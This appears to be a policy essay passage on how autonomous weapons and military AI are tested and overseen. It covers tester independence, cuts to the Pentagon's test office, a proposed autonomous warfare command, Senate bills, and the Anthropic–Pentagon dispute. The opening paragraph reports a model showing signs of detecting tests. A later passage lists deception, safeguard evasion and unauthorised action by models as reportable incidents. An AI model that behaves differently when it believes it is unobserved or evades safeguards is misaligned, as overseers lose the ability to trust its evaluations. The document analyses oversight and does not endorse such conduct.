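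Some of the newest language models add another difficulty because they show signs of detecting when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more such signs in this model. This does not prove that the model behaves worse when it does not detect a test. But using test results to predict behaviour in service requires assuming that the model behaves the same in both, and repeating a test it can recognise does not check that assumption. Testers could make their scenarios harder to tell from real work and compare the model's actions in them with records of its actions in service.

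## Who judges the evidence, and how independent they are

Testers choose the conditions of a trial, decide which runs to discard and judge whether a failure came from the weapon or from the test range. Suppose a drone makes 100 trial attacks and fails in four. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 9%. If the testers blame three of the failures on faulty range equipment and exclude those runs, one failure in 97 remains and the limit falls to about 5%. They may be right about the equipment, but people whose careers depend on the drone entering service will find that explanation easier to believe.

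A tester's independence therefore affects how much confidence a pass should give. Suppose officials initially think a weapon is as likely to be acceptable as not. If an independent tester passes 95% of acceptable weapons and 10% of unacceptable ones, officials can be about 90% sure that a weapon it passes is acceptable. If a tester under pressure to approve passes 99% of acceptable weapons and 50% of unacceptable ones, they can be only 66% sure. A failure is stronger evidence when it comes from the tester under pressure. Officials can then be 98% sure that the weapon is unacceptable, compared with 95% if the independent tester fails it.

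Independence is of little use without time and access, as the case of the Nimrod's independent adviser shows.

### The Pentagon's independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would assess the weapons those services wanted to buy. The president appoints the director, and the Senate confirms the choice. If the office oversaw the tank-hunting drone, the director would approve the Army's test plan and later report on whether the testing was adequate and the drone effective. The report goes to Congress as well as the defence secretary, which makes a bad result harder to hide. But the director cannot stop the Army from fielding the drone, and works for a defence secretary who can shrink the office.

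In May 2025, Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which had 94 staff, to keep only 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. In his memo, he cited an internal review that had found redundant functions, not required by law, that hindered the quick delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programmes. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

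The expected saving is about 0.03% of the $1.14 trillion in that year's defence bill, so the case for the cuts depends mainly on speed. That case has some merit, because the services' own agencies still run the trials, and an office that repeated their work would delay weapons that soldiers need. But autonomous weapons require more oversight work. A missile with a fixed design may need one thorough assessment, while a drone whose recognition network engineers retrain every month could need twelve a year.

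### The push for speed

Under the White House's June 2026 order on military AI, the updated directive on autonomy in weapons was due a month before the standard methods testers would use to check compliance with it.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. It is to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army or Navy. Hegseth said the command would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and let troops, engineers and entrepreneurs adapt weapons together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He presented this as the lesson of Ukraine, where success depends on how fast a force can adapt.

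Close contact between crews and engineers could make weapons safer. If a drone turns towards a friendly truck, its crew could tell the engineers the same day and have a correction within weeks. Crews also notice hazards that outsiders miss. But letting the same group decide whether the correction works is a problem, because everyone in it wants the drone back in use.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable that the project's leaders issued on 30 November. They planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities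 as necessary" if Congress does not act. Parts of the new organisation could therefore start work before Congress has decided who should check its weapons.

### Would the command test its own weapons?

The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar body in June. Bill Sponsor's copy of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's version of the annual defence bill, lists it in section 917 as the United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that the command would have "special test and evaluation authorities" and limited power to buy equipment.

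PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an automated summary of the bill, describes the commander as the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, able to buy test equipment and prototypes under contracts of up to $20 million each. Such a summary is weak evidence of what a bill requires, and the exact legal wording matters here. If the command only took over the job of the Army's test agency, the director of operational testing could still approve its plans and report on its results, but if it also replaced the director, nobody outside the command would have to agree that a trial was adequate.

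Either way, the commander would have a conflict of interest. According to Arms Control Today, the proposed command's other duties would include training, doctrine and the use of the weapons in operations. A commander who had promised drones for a coming operation would have to decide whether a failed trial should delay them. The Army's test agency also belongs to the service that wants the drone, but its head does not command the units waiting for it.

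### Putting the rules into law

The committee's bill would also have written much of the existing directive into law. This matters because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but needs Congress to change a statute. As Arms Control Today describes the framework, weapons would have to:

- let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
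- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

The test office would have to ensure that the weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to slow the weapons down. The text largely follows a bill by Reed and Senator Chris Coons, with substantial parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

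The requirement for records would help testers most, because they could use the records to find attacks that hit the right target for the wrong reason. The requirement for supervision is easier to meet without effective supervision, since a drone with a stop button lets its operator intervene, even if an operator watching six drones would often press the button too late. The framework's robustness standard is that a weapon should "minimize failures", which gives testers no number to check.

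Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced on 8 June, would set stricter rules on who judges the evidence. The director of operational testing would approve operational test plans for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. These weapons would have to be tested regardless of how the Pentagon bought them or whether they were on the testing office's oversight list. The Pentagon's chief AI officer would have to turn the department's ethical principles into "concrete, testable requirements" and issue guidance that covers attempts to manipulate the weapon. Defensive weapons such as the Patriot would lose their exemption from senior review if they covered densely populated areas.

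Under one clause in Schiff's bill, an uncrewed weapon that lost contact with its operator could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. A tank-hunting drone would have to stop looking for new targets whenever the enemy jammed its radio link. The rule would protect friendly troops from a drone that nobody can recall, but it would also remove much of autonomy's advantage over remote control. If the Army's alternative during jamming was to send a crewed vehicle, the rule might endanger more soldiers than it protected.

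The bill is weaker on human supervision. Under the bill, tests "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation, so a programme short of time could leave out the tests that show whether supervision works.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require a senior official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to confirm in writing that an application had met minimum requirements, including realistic tests. The Defense Department would normally notify Congress 15 days before first deploying a new category of application, with a summary of the testing, but in extraordinary circumstances it could do so up to 48 hours afterwards. The bill covers both weapons and software that recommends targets, so it would apply to systems that the Pentagon's guidance on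 testing autonomy leaves out. But the official who approves a system would still work for the department that wants to use it, and 15 days gives congressional staff little time to question the summary.

The House seems to have left more to the Pentagon. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House version of the defence bill required updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. An update could strengthen or weaken the policy, depending on what the law requires it to contain.

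### Who would collect the incident reports

The Senate committee proposed a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Schiff's bill would have the test office run a central repository for operational incidents, failures and unintended behaviour, but it does not name near misses. If a supervisor stopped a drone just before it hit a friendly truck, the attempted attack would probably still count as unintended behaviour, but a unit might decide there was nothing to report if the truck happened to drive away in time.

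It makes sense for the test office to keep the records, because a unit may be reluctant to report its own mistakes to the commander who decides on promotions. The office would also need each weapon's hours of use to turn the reports into rates. Schiff's bill would have the director set standards for collecting data after fielding, which could include hours of use.

The company that made the AI sees some warning signs first. Gillibrand's definition of an incident includes deceptive behaviour, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action by a model, if nobody had already disclosed it to the department. A developer might see such behaviour in another customer's work months before it appears in a military system.

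### The defence bill of December 2026

The proposals had a difficult passage through Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to bring the committee's bill to the floor, when a vote to limit debate got 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed.

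On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own bill and the one the House had passed. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day. The House document, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, still had a blank for its bill number. Both chambers still had to pass the proposal before it could go to the president.

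The negotiated text does include some provisions on testing. Section 218, on an alternative test pathway for certain programmes, has the same heading as a section of the Senate committee's bill. Section 212 covers the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and section 226 covers autonomy requirements for uncrewed vessels. Section 217 creates or changes a "test and evaluation repository", but this belongs to the Pentagon's manager of test ranges and may have nothing to do with incidents. These headings do not show whether Congress would reverse any of the cuts to the test office.

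It is unconfirmed whether the negotiated bill kept the committee's framework for autonomous weapons, its incident repository, the robotics command, or any of the stricter clauses from Schiff's or Gillibrand's bills. The negotiated bill's opening titles on buying and testing weapons do not settle whether the committee's provisions survived, because the committee had placed its sections on the command, autonomous weapons and human oversight in later parts of its own bill.

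### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the right to judge

A dispute earlier in 2026 raised the question of whether a developer may decide that its product is not reliable enough for a weapon. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its language models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, one of which was fully autonomous weapons. (The other was mass surveillance of Americans.)

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement in February that the most capable AI models available were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

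The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a company dictating the terms of its operational decisions. After Anthropic refused to give way, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Amodei made a claim about reliability, which tests could support or refute, while Parnell made one about authority. Even if the Pentagon is right that elected governments should decide how to fight, the models could still be too unreliable. Neither statement included a failure rate for a specific weapon and task.

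Anthropic knows how its models were trained and where they tend to fail, and it gives up sales by calling them inadequate, so its warning is more credible than a claim of reliability would have been. But it had other reasons to refuse, including its principles and its reputation for caution, and it could not test a model inside a secret weapon whose design it had never seen. The Pentagon knows the weapon, the mission and the enemy, but it wants the capability, and its 2024 manual on operational testing had no procedures for generative AI.

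An outside tester could examine the claim about reliability if Anthropic provided access to the model and its records of known failures, and the Pentagon provided realistic missions and an agreed limit on mistaken attacks. The test office is the obvious candidate because it reports to Congress and can handle secret programmes, but it would need staff who understand language models, and it is losing people and money.
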